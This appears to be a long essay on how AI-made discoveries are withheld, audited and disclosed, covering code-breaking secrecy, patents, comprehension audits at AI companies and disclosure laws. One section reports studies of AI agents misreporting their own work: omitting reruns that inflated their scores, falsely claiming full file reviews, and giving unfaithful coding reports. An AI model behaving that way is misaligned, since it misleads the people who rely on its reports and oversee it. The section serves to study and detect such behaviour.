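The government may soon control more of the research that uses AI to break codes. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, relays a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused this work, and that the NSA is considering security clearances for the people who do it and a "first look" at what they find. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, the rules might also limit how commercial users can use AI to find weaknesses. A first look would be a precaution, but it would also give the NSA power, because the agency breaks codes itself and would learn of new methods before almost anyone outside the company that found them. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, which only people with classified access can answer.

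Such rules could also hide reassuring results. Cryptographers trust a system because many capable people have tried to break it and failed. CIRG therefore asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each. If a company spends a million dollars using a model to attack an algorithm and fails, that result is useful to everyone who relies on the algorithm but tells an attacker little. Neither of the usual reasons for secrecy applies to such failures, but companies rarely have much reason to publish them.

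### Proving that a result exists without revealing it

Google tried a compromise between publishing and secrecy in spring 2026. Its researchers had designed a smaller circuit for running Shor's algorithm, which a quantum computer could use to break elliptic-curve encryption. They announced the circuit's size but published a zero-knowledge proof instead of the design. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

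Commenters on Aaronson's *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* figured out how this proof works. The researchers committed to a secret circuit by publishing a hash of it. A public program then used the hash to generate 9,024 test cases, ran the circuit on them, and counted its parts. The proof certifies that the program ran on a circuit with that hash, and that the circuit passed the tests and stayed within the stated limits. One version needs at most 1,175 logical (error-corrected) qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive basic operation. Because the tests depend on the hash, Google could not easily choose a circuit that worked only on convenient cases.

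The tests make the claim very credible, but they don't prove that the circuit always works. A circuit that failed on 1% of cases would almost certainly fail at least one of the 9,024 random tests, but one that failed on one case in 10,000 would pass them all about 40% of the time. The difference between always working and almost always working hardly matters to someone deciding whether to replace old encryption.

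Aaronson doubted that the secrecy would achieve much, because once other groups know that a smaller circuit exists, they may soon find it. One of his readers recalled an attack that was announced without details in 2017 and that somebody else reconstructed within a week. Aaronson had wondered whether the field was approaching the point that physicists reached in 1940, when Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated how much uranium a bomb would need and did not publish the answer. The cryptographers he most respects rejected the comparison, telling him that their field has decades of experience with this and "the answer is that you publish".

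A zero-knowledge proof is useful when the public needs to believe a result but not to know how it works. Outsiders can verify the finding but cannot understand, improve or teach it, so the proof does little to advance the field. It also hides only the method, so Anthropic and OpenAI could not have used one to prove their December discoveries without saying which encryption they had weakened, which is part of what they want to keep secret.

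### Results kept for profit

Commercial secrets attract less attention because nobody has to warn the public about them. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that improves computer programs by proposing changes, testing them and building on the best. One rule it produced assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google reported that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources and had been in use for more than a year before the announcement.

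Google withheld the rule from the public, but its engineers understood it. The rule is a few lines of code, and Google preferred it to a neural network partly because people could read and debug it. Google published the code when it described AlphaEvolve. Other companies probably lost little by waiting for the rule, since it was tailored to Google's own workloads. They lost more by not knowing for a year that an AI system could make this kind of discovery. With that knowledge, a rival might have started a similar project, and a regulator might have asked what else the system was improving.

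Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of Google DeepMind, has been more secretive. In February 2026 it published a technical report on its drug design engine, IsoDDE. The reported results include more than double the accuracy of AlphaFold 3, an earlier model, on difficult predictions of how drug-like molecules attach to proteins. The company did not explain in the report how the model achieves these results, and it has not released the model. Academic chemists therefore know that much better predictions are possible but do not know how to make them.

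AlphaFold 3 shows that outside pressure can change such a decision. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic described it in *Nature* in May 2024 without releasing the code, and more than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of complaint. The code came out for academic use that November. By then, other groups had been able to build models of similar quality, partly because the paper described the method in detail. Anyone trying to match IsoDDE has much less information to work from.

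### Why patent law may now encourage secrecy

Patents exist partly to get inventions into the public record. An inventor who wants one has to describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it. In the United States, the patent office normally publishes the application 18 months after filing, and the patent expires about 20 years after filing. The alternative is a trade secret, which can last forever but doesn't protect against a rival who discovers the same thing independently or works it out by taking the product apart.

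AI makes patents less dependable. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court held that only a human being can be an inventor, and the UK Supreme Court reached a similar result in 2023. Under the US patent office's guidance of November 2025, AI is a tool, and a person must have conceived the invention by forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing. If an AI system conceived the whole invention, there is no inventor and no valid patent, so a company that disclosed it would have no patent to stop others from using it.

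At the enzyme laboratory, for example, the agent found the temperature order and no member of staff knows it exists, so it would be hard to name a person who conceived it. If the head of the laboratory eventually reads the notes file and sees that the method is valuable, her safest course may be to keep it secret. Rivals cannot work out the order of the tests by examining the finished enzymes. The inventorship rule therefore encourages secrecy most strongly for discoveries to which people contributed little, and outsiders would learn the most from the disclosure of those same discoveries.

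The effect is weaker for drugs. Chemists usually choose, alter and test the molecules that an AI proposes, and some of them may well count as inventors. Once a pill is on sale, other chemists will soon find out what is in it, so the company has a strong reason to seek a patent. But a patent on the molecule need not disclose the model that found it, so the company could keep the model secret and use it to find more drugs.

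Patents do little to explain how companies handle mathematical discoveries, because nobody can patent a theorem. AI companies publish theorems anyway, since a famous proof advertises the model that found it. This suggests that the public record will be more complete in subjects where discoveries bring prestige than in those where they bring revenue.

### How much is withheld at any time

A simple formula connects these delays to the total amount of withheld knowledge. Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, was meant for queues. In a steady state, the number of people in a shop equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time they stay. For discoveries:

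results withheld = results per month × average months before release

If AI companies produce 100 results a month and hold each for six months, 600 are secret at any time. The cases above give an idea of real delays. The last column shows how many results would be secret at the same rate if companies held every result as long as in that case.

| Case | Known delay | Secret at any time |
|---|---|---|
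| Lattice papers | At least 14 days, from the private briefing to publication | At least 47 |
| Unique games proof | About 13 days, from the date in the paper's file name to its release | About 43 |
| AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule | More than a year in use | More than 1,200 |

The unique games proof was part of OpenAI's October release. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that the company released those results together on the recommendation of an advisory group of distinguished mathematicians. Releasing results in batches adds to the delay, because a result that is ready early has to wait for the others.

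Little's law also shows why a large number of secrets can be harmless. A company that produced 10,000 minor results a month and published each after two weeks would always be withholding nearly 5,000, but the public would soon get all of them. Results that are never published are worse because they accumulate. If a company produced 100 results a month and kept 5 of them secret permanently, it would add 60 secrets a year with no upper limit. Little's law would no longer apply because the number of secrets would never reach a steady state.

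Nobody outside the companies knows the true rate or delays. A company could easily fix part of this by publishing the dates when its model found each result and when its staff confirmed it. Regulators could ask for the same dates, in confidence, for results that are still secret. Anthropic and OpenAI may have good security reasons for hiding the exact dates of their cryptographic discoveries, but those reasons would not apply to a theorem or a scheduling rule.

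### Two proofs three hours apart

An unpublished discovery matters less if someone else is about to make it. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes a case from unclonable encryption, which uses quantum physics to stop anyone from splitting an encrypted message into two readable copies. Earlier methods were either inefficient or secure only under certain assumptions. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, and two professors in California, Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, separately used the same new model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, to prove that an efficient version needs no such assumptions. They submitted their papers three hours and 18 minutes apart.

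Ragavan let the model run for two hours at a time, checked its progress and redirected it, while Ananth and Sahai used a custom system that had AI models propose and criticise solutions. Because these methods differed, the result did not depend on one clever prompt. Ragavan had failed to solve the problem by himself a couple of years earlier, but this time the whole effort took about two weeks.

The coincidence was less remarkable because Ragavan and Sahai had both heard the question at the same institute earlier that month. The model's first construction was also essentially one that Anne Broadbent and her colleagues had published that year, and the new contribution was the proof that it was secure enough. The case shows that people with the same public model and the same public question can reach the same answer at almost the same time. It is weaker evidence about a discovery made with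 an internal model on a question nobody else has thought to ask.

Independent discovery was common long before AI. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that it is the normal pattern in science, and the US Supreme Court cited his work in *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974) when it reasoned that protecting trade secrets would not deprive society of many inventions for long. How long a secret lasts depends heavily on how many people are looking for it. If each rival has a 10% chance of finding it in any month, the secret lasts an average of ten months with one rival and less than seven weeks with ten.

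Rediscovery does not always put a result in the public record. Anthropic and OpenAI both found weaknesses in current encryption, and both kept the details secret. A second discovery makes a secret harder to exploit alone and more likely to leak, but the public learns nothing if both discoverers have the same reasons for silence. Ragavan and Ananth published because academics get credit for publishing. The more research moves from universities to companies, the less often rediscovery will lead to publication.

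### Researchers who stop sharing

Easy rediscovery also gives people a reason to hide their questions. Ananth says that when someone mentions an open problem, people now first check whether GPT can solve it. If a researcher describes a promising idea in a talk, an audience member may therefore publish the result two weeks later. Tao warned in September 2026 that researchers may begin to hide promising ideas. This would damage mathematics more than hiding finished proofs, because colleagues and students often start their own work from unfinished ideas.

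Some researchers also fear that AI companies will learn their ideas from what they type into AI tools. Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026) summarises two disputes that Tom Howarth reported in *Science*. After OpenAI announced its solution to a major mathematical problem, Tristan Buckmaster asked whether his and Alpöge's work with OpenAI's coding tool could have contributed. OpenAI said that its investigation had ruled this out. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist, raised a similar concern when Anthropic announced a new enzyme system of a kind his group had long studied, because the group had let Claude read its unpublished drafts. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations. Neither researcher claimed to have proof.

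Without copying anyone's draft, an AI company that analysed many of its users' conversations together might see which problems were attracting attention and where researchers seemed close to a breakthrough. Removing names would not hide much in a field where only six people work on a question. Howarth presents this as a possible risk, not a known occurrence, and the researchers he spoke to still use AI. Some scientists can run an open model on their own computers instead, but it may be weaker.

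Nobody has measured how many scientists are hiding ideas. There are better data on programmers, who used to share a great deal on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site. "Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms" (2024), by Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs, compares it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, where fewer people could use ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less helpful. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% relative to these sites. Both experienced users and beginners posted less, and the decline included good posts as well as poor ones.

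The number of new questions kept falling, to fewer than 4,000 a month by December 2025, compared with roughly 200,000 at the site's peak in the mid-2010s. ChatGPT doesn't account for the whole decline, because it began before 2022 and many common questions already had answers. But when a programmer solves an unusual problem with a chatbot, the solution usually stays in a private conversation. The next person with the same problem has to ask a chatbot too, and only the company that runs it can see that both people asked.

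### When public knowledge could collapse

In "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" (2026), Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar use a mathematical model to study where such a process might lead. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own situation, and each kind makes the other more valuable. For example, a doctor needs to know both how a disease behaves and what is unusual about her patient.

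When people work to understand their own situation, they also add a little to what everyone knows. A doctor who investigates a strange case, for example, may tell her colleagues what she found. She does not get the full benefit of her investigation, so she has no particular reason to keep investigating for their sake. If an AI system gives her good advice about the patient, she no longer needs to investigate. Her decisions improve at first, but her colleagues stop learning from her cases.

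In the model, general knowledge shrinks towards nothing when the AI's advice is more accurate than a certain threshold and people respond by sharply cutting their own effort. This happens even though everyone still gets excellent personal advice. More accurate AI therefore makes people better off up to a point, after which it can make them worse off.

A much simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows how a threshold can arise. Suppose a community's general knowledge loses 10% of its value each year as facts go out of date, and that without AI, people's own work would add 20%. If AI takes over 40% of that work, people add only 12%, and knowledge still grows by 2% a year. If AI takes over 60%, they add 8%, and knowledge shrinks by 2% a year, which would halve it in about 34 years. Near the tipping point of 50%, a small improvement in AI would turn slow growth into slow decline, and nobody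 would notice much difference in the first year.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that general knowledge comes from human effort. That assumption fits Stack Overflow fairly well but fits mathematics in 2026 badly, where AI systems produced hundreds of new public results in a single month. If AI systems can add to general knowledge and their owners publish what they find, the public stock could grow even while people contribute less. It could still shrink as the model describes if the owners keep the findings to themselves, so publication matters more as AI does more of the research.

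Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar also find that better ways of pooling what people learn always make them better off and make collapse less likely. A chatbot company could help by publishing solutions that its users had found and tested, with their permission and without their names. Programmers might readily agree, since many used to share such answers for free, but a mathematician halfway through a proof probably would not.

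## Can anyone audit work that no person fully understands?

Even if a company published everything its AI systems found, outsiders might be unable to check it. Suppose a customer of the enzyme laboratory hires an auditor to find out whether the lower failure rate is real and likely to last. The auditor needs to know what the laboratory claims and how it reached that claim, and she needs a person who can answer for it and a way to test it. The laboratory can easily provide the test, since she can have the same enzymes tested in the old order and the new one. But the claim is in four lines that none of the staff has read, and nobody can answer her questions about them.

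Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, distinguish auditability from explainability. An auditor can assess a system against a set standard even if nobody can explain its inner workings, as long as she has good documents, traceable data and access to logs. Opaque knowledge may therefore still be auditable. But they find that developers often treat such record-keeping as optional and too slow for a fast-moving industry.

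| Store | The claim | How the system reached it | Someone to answer for it | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Visible only in behaviour, or in the model's answers to questions | No record links a skill to the training that produced it | Staff can answer for the training, but rarely for one skill | Try the model on cases with known answers |
| Agent memory | Usually in plain words | Sometimes, if the agent noted it or the software kept a log | Whoever runs the agent, if that person has read the notes | Repeat the procedure |
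| Machine-only archive | In plain words, among a great many others | Partly, in posts and replies | Often nobody | Repeat any work that a post describes well enough |

An AI-written Lean proof contains an exact claim and every step of the argument, and a program can reliably check them. The proof may lack only a person who can answer for it. Most research is harder to audit because no program can certify that an experiment was sensible.

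### Lost understanding inside AI companies

AI research at AI companies is a good test of whether audits can work, because AI already does much of it and mistakes can carry over into the next model. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts Anthropic's share above 80% in May 2026, up from a few per cent in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024.

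Anthropic reported that by August, Claude was "leading" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that it did most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised, corrected and approved. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all that without understanding the result. People still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* from Britain's AI Security Institute. But Anthropic estimates that people make less than 10% of the decisions about direction, according to The Decoder. Both can be true if the few decisions left to people are the most important ones.

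Some staff at AI companies say they are losing track of the work. An Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that his colleagues were losing "the ability and the will" to take real ownership of research that models drive, and that he barely looked at raw code himself. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said that people still read the code about one model generation ago, but now have to ask one copy of the model to read what another has written. These three people chose to speak and may not be representative, but they work where the research happens and describe much the same experience.

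Bodkin and colleagues think the immediate problem is volume. Experts could probably follow most of what the models write, but it arrives faster than they can read it. If they miss a flaw that affects how the next model learns, the company may have to retrain that model, or may never notice the flaw.

Because outsiders cannot see the companies' private code, Bodkin and colleagues measured human review in open-source AI projects. They compared pull requests (proposed code changes) in 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations between two periods: the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, and the nine months to June 2026.

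| Measure | Early 2024 | By June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code that a typical regular contributor submitted per quarter | 6,260 lines | 17,720 lines |
| Share of accepted changes that another person reviewed, where no AI use was detectable | Nearly 80% | Nearly 80% |
| The same share for accounts that submit changes in bulk | About 50% | Below 30% |
| Reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines, where no AI use was detectable | 4.0 | 1.8 |
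| Reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines, where AI use was detectable | No such changes found | 1.4 |

Reviewers still look at most changes, but they leave only 36% to 46% as many comments per line as before. They may not be working any less, because contributors submit about 2.8 times as much code. At those rates, the total number of comments would be level or somewhat higher.

The comment rate is an imperfect measure of attention. The line counts include automatically generated files, which few people would comment on, and cleaner code needs fewer comments. In projects that were active throughout, review of the bulk accounts fell only to about 40%. The companies' habits may also be better or worse than those of open-source projects.

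### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly through a comprehension audit, in which independent examiners ask the people responsible for a piece of work to explain it, much as in a thesis defence. Nuclear plant operators already must pass examinations to get a licence, but Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme that makes an AI company show such understanding before it continues its research.

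The auditors first learn the company's systems, then follow its work as it happens. They choose what to audit from the company's "contributions", pieces of work that change its products or beliefs, such as a new training recipe or a finished experiment. Hundreds of agents may have worked on one contribution, but whoever directed them and accepted the results is accountable for all of it.

The auditors choose some contributions because of warning signs, such as a team whose output triples while its reviewers comment less. They choose others at random, which allows a simple calculation. If a fraction f of all contributions would fail and the auditors examine n of them:

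chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of the company's work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure. If 5% would fail, the auditors need 90 audits for the same chance. Random audits are therefore good at detecting widespread failures across a company, but can easily miss failures confined to a single team.

The auditors prepare first and notify the contributors only shortly before the meeting, so that nobody has time to catch up. In a meeting of up to about 90 minutes, the contributors explain what their work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display a file, but not to analyse it or answer questions. The auditors may use AI to prepare, but must know the work well enough to run the meeting themselves.

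No single contributor has to know everything, but at least one of them must be able to answer for each important aspect. The depth they need varies:

| Depth required | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the software behaves, and the process behind the work |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of the results |
| Limited | What happens inside the model, and why the model behaves as it does |

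Contributors need to know no more about the model's inner workings than the rest of the field does. Almost every team would fail without this allowance, but it also means that the audit doesn't cover most unexpressed knowledge. A team could pass even if its model had invented the training method and nobody knew why the method worked, as long as the team understood the code and the experiments.

The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for improvement, or a fail. Claude Fable drafted two fictional cases to illustrate the standard, and Bodkin and colleagues edited them. In one, a team's program tests many versions of a model and promotes the best. The team leader explains the design well and says that the program excludes any test that stops early. When an auditor asks to see the code that does this, a colleague discovers that the program fills in the missing scores with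 the median of the completed tests, so a version with an unfinished test could win. Nobody knows whether this has happened. The team fails, although somebody had reviewed every change to the code.

In the other case, an engineer discarded a strange test result for a poor reason and cannot say what caused it. But the engineer can list the likely causes, knows which to check first and admits the weakness when an auditor asks. The team passes, with advice to be more careful, because the audit tests whether people understand their work. Other checks cover whether the work is good.

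After a failure, the company must stop releasing anything that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the contributors show that they understand it. They can appeal to a review board, but the halt continues during the appeal. If a unit fails repeatedly, or fails on a critical system, it loses permission to release anything and the company has to withdraw the affected releases. Individuals face no penalty, which gives them less reason to bluff. The enzyme laboratory's staff would fail this standard within minutes and would then have to read the notes file.

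### Costs, cheating and the lack of trials

The audits would take little time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two auditors about three months, or 1,000 hours between them, plus 150 hours from the company's staff. That is about 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours per audit, not counting the work of giving the auditors access.

The larger burden is the studying staff would have to do to pass. A team that ships eight times as much code as before can't read it all with the same care. It would have to slow down or organise the code so that fewer parts needed close attention. A company that took the audits seriously might therefore fall behind a rival that did not. This is a strong argument for eventually making audits compulsory, as Bodkin and colleagues favour.

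Bodkin and colleagues expect some people to cram or to have an AI feed them answers. Short notice and follow-up questions should catch anyone who has only memorised a summary. It would be harder to stop a team from appointing one member to study everything the agents produce while the others carry on as before, because the rules require only one person who can answer. This might be acceptable until that person left. For important systems, the rules would then give the remaining contributors about two months to regain the understanding.

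Auditors may also go easy on a company that pays them or can shut them out. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI let METR see the model's raw reasoning under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve the published post. An auditor with the power to halt a release would need more independence than METR had. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedding outside evaluators, but neither commitment covers testing what company staff understand.

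Nobody has tried a comprehension audit. The proposed pilot would have no power to halt anything, and would mainly test whether the process is practical and whether auditors who grade separately agree at least 90% of the time. Bodkin and colleagues admit that if the auditors found few gaps, either the staff understood their work or the examination was too easy. A trial could help to show which by including a few teams that had secretly agreed not to study what their agents produced, and checking whether the auditors noticed.

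### AI systems that misreport their own work

Auditors prepare by reading records, and AI systems increasingly write those records. The systems' accounts of their own work are often wrong, and the errors usually make the work look better than it was.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in the kind of research that comprehension audits would cover. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method. The target was a recent human method that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for speed, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5 achieved essentially none.

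The models' write-ups gave a better impression of the work than their transcripts did. Both models had repeatedly rerun nearly identical training, which can make a useless method look good because scores vary by chance. If the scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true level. The transcripts show both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 wrote there that its own were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Readers of the write-ups would have learned little of this, since Sol's left the reruns out and Fable 5's referred to them only briefly.

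Both write-ups also overstated how new the methods were. Owen and Bye found the write-ups misleading mostly by omission, because they described the methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or already existed. A reader who checked each sentence for errors might therefore have found none.

Agents also misreport simpler work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and compared their final reports with logs of what they had read. All the files fitted in the models' context windows, so a full review was possible. But in 67.9% of 1,140 runs the agent missed at least one file, even though a file counted as read if the agent had read a single distinctive line of it. In 80.4% of these incomplete reviews, or more than half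 of all runs, the agent either claimed to have read everything or did not disclose the gap.

These false claims concealed failures. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. Newer versions of several of the models have since come out.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined real conversations between programmers and coding agents. Of 435 work reports, 37% contained at least one claim that was false or unsupported by the agent's records. In a separate collection of claims that agents withdrew when challenged, most overstated success. For example, one agent said its change would create a database's missing tables. But its code discarded every instruction for creating them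 because each began with a comment, and the programmer found out when the same errors came back.

In all three studies, researchers could compare the agents' reports with detailed logs. Auditors should do the same, and treat an agent's report as a claim that needs evidence. A finished paper may not be enough to audit the work behind it. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) describes a study that found integrity problems in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers, and notes the limits of checking only the final manuscript.

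The logs are often too long for a person to read, so auditors will need software to search them. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares a report with the log behind it. It scored 93% on a measure that gives faithful and unfaithful reports equal weight, about 13 points higher than the same model scored when just asked to find unfaithful claims. The detector runs on GPT-6 Astra, so it may share blind spots with any agent that runs on that model. Translating a model's internal activity into text could add evidence that the log lacks, but the translations still include invented claims.

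### The khipu problem

A log is useful only while somebody can make sense of it. Inca officials kept records on khipus, sets of knotted cords, and relied on specialists to read them. Scholars can read the numbers on a large share of the many surviving khipus, but mostly do not know what the numbers refer to. Tallam (2026), in *The Khipu Problem*, argues that AI records could also outlast the knowledge needed to interpret them. A company might keep every prompt, log and approval, but be unable to tell which ones belonged to a given decision after the engineers who knew how they fitted together had left.

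The risk is greater when several systems share a decision. One model may look up documents, another may propose an action, a program may check permissions, and a person may approve the result. Tallam calls the whole sequence an episode, and lists seven things that a later reader must be able to recover about it without relying on anyone's memory:

| What a later reader must recover | For the enzyme agent |
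|---|---|
| Which events belong to the episode | Which tests and notes led to the new temperature order |
| Who requested the work | The scientist who asked the agent to plan the tests |
| Whose authority the system acted under | Whether the head of the laboratory had allowed it to change the method |
| What limits applied | Which files and instruments it could use |
| What evidence it used, ignored or could not see | Whether it had humidity readings as well as temperatures |
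| Which models and software did the work | Whether the laboratory updated the agent during the eight months |
| What the outcome was | When the agent adopted the new order |

An institution's response to a gap in the evidence should depend on the kind of gap. If an approval is missing, people can look for it. If they disagree about whether a document affected a decision, they can review the case. Tallam is most concerned about "structurally unreadable" evidence, where nobody can say what fact would settle the matter. If a system cannot keep a readable record of an important action, Tallam would generally have the system stop, narrow the action or refer it to a person.

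Tallam, who works at the AI company Kamiwaza, gives no real example of an AI archive that has become unreadable. Logs in ordinary language should also stay readable longer than knots, and future AI systems may be good at piecing them together. The list is more useful for assigning responsibility than for understanding an agent's work. Someone who recovered all seven items about the enzyme agent would know when it changed the order, who authorized the change and what data it was based on, but might still not know why the new order works.

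### Turning implicit knowledge into items people can check

In *Position*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) (a different group from the designers of the Agent-Native Research Artifact) want to put reasoning into a form that people can inspect and endorse. They argue that current methods leave people nothing to endorse, because nobody can read a model's weights, and tested claims look the same as guesses in an agent's notes.

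Their solution is the "knowledge object", a short entry that an AI system drafts from its work with people. It contains a claim, the evidence, the conditions under which the claim holds, and a record of who has checked it. In their example, the claim is that a common way of programming database connections causes trouble above 100 requests per second. The evidence is 12 past failures and some load tests, and a senior engineer called Alice has endorsed the entry for web services. When her colleague Bob finds an exception, he adds it, and later users see both judgments.

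An entry for the enzyme laboratory could list the claim that the new temperature order halves failures, the eight months of tests behind it, the enzymes and instruments it is limited to, and the fact that nobody has checked it. That would give the auditor much more to work with than the original four lines.

People might be unable to check entries as fast as AI systems write them, as has already happened with proofs. Liu and colleagues reply that most entries can simply be labeled as unchecked, and they compare this to Wikipedia, where only about 0.1% of articles have passed the most rigorous review. They add that if one engineer checks an entry, 99 others can rely on it. This is a good answer for practical advice that many people reuse, but a weaker one for research findings that only a few specialists will ever need.

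The proposal is also untested, and it may work worst for the knowledge that people understand least. Liu and colleagues expect people to be able to judge an entry because they helped do the work behind it. Nobody at the enzyme laboratory helped find the temperature order, so nobody could responsibly endorse it without new experiments. An AI system might also overstate the evidence in an entry, as agents do in their reports. If the knowledge is a skill spread across a model's weights, the system might produce a neat rule that has little to do with how the skill works. People could check the rule by following it and seeing whether they get the same results as the system.

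### What developers must disclose

Outsiders cannot audit work they don't know exists, so disclosure laws matter. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from using models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of these internal risks, normally every three months. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

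New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar framework. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. *AI #179 Part 2*, by thezvi, describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would make the framework federal law, including its reports on the risks of internal use.

The EU AI Act requires more detailed records, but mainly for products. According to Verma and colleagues, developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or health care, must keep technical documentation and logs, and in some cases an independent body inspects the system. Article 14 also requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' capabilities and limits, although Bodkin and colleagues note that it does not specify how well they must understand them.

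Most of the Act does not cover research before a product goes on the market, and a model that a company uses only internally may never count as on the market. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models fills some of this gap. Signatories that develop the most advanced models agree to assess severe risks throughout a model's life and to give the EU's AI Office a safety report on each model they bring to market.

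These rules focus on danger. None requires a company to reveal what an internal model has discovered, or to show that anyone on staff understands the model's work. A developer whose model had found a much better way to make enzymes could comply with all of them without disclosing the discovery. US bank regulators, who expect banks to document and test the models they rely on, left generative AI out of their revised guidance in 2026 because it is "novel and rapidly evolving".

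Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much of their research AI does, but Bodkin and colleagues know of no leading developer that publishes a measure of how well people understand what the AI produces. California could ask for its confidential summaries to also include the share of new research code that a person has read and a list of the important results that nobody on the staff can explain.

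## What could be recovered if the AI systems failed?

A list of the results that nobody on the staff can explain would also show a company what it could lose if its AI systems failed, though the actual loss would depend on the kind of failure. The enzyme laboratory's staff can wait if their agent stops working for an afternoon, but if it never came back, they would be left with a notes file, eight months of test records and their memory of how they used to do the work.

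### Four ways to lose an AI system

In a short outage, the system stops for hours or days and then returns unchanged. In a withdrawal, its owner or a government cuts off users' access, but the system still exists. In a loss of trust, the system still runs, but people discover that it is unreliable or deceptive and can't safely keep using it. In a lasting loss of hardware, such as when a war cuts off the supply of chips, too few machines remain to run the system.

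| Failure | Weights | Files | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short outage | Intact, and soon back in use | Readable, unless they are on the same service | Have to manage at once with the skills they have |
| Withdrawal | Intact, but out of users' reach | Users keep whatever is on their own machines | Can switch to another model, if there is one |
| Loss of trust | Intact, but unsafe to rely on | In doubt until somebody tests them | Have to judge which results have evidence of their own |
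| Lasting loss of hardware | Survive on disks, with few machines to run them | Readable if they are in ordinary language | Have to do the work themselves, perhaps for years |

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to switch off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The order did not detail the security concern. Anthropic understood it to be about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and thought the evidence too weak to justify recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the government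 lifted the controls on 30 June and that Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day.

Users were therefore without the two models for almost three weeks, with no warning. Nothing suggests that any knowledge was permanently lost, since Anthropic still had the weights and its other models kept running. But the effect on a laboratory would have depended on where its knowledge was stored. If an agent running on Fable 5 had written its methods in a notes file on the laboratory's computer, a different model could have read the file and continued the work. A skill that existed only in Fable 5's weights would have been unavailable. This is a good reason for agents to write down what they learn, even if nobody reads it at the time.

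After a loss of trust, the knowledge is still there, but people no longer know which parts to believe. Suppose engineers discover that a model has been making up some of its measurements. Every finding that relies on the model's reports is then in doubt unless it has independent evidence. A Lean proof is still correct whatever wrote it, and a drug that passed trials run by people still works. The enzyme laboratory could test the new temperature order against the old one in a few weeks. If a company had 400 such methods and one team took two days to test each, the work would take 800 working days, or more than three years. The company would have to know which methods mattered most and which later models were trained on the faulty model's output.

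### Keeping the weights and being able to run them

Storing a model is easy. Developers often use 16 bits for each parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters needs

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 16 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes

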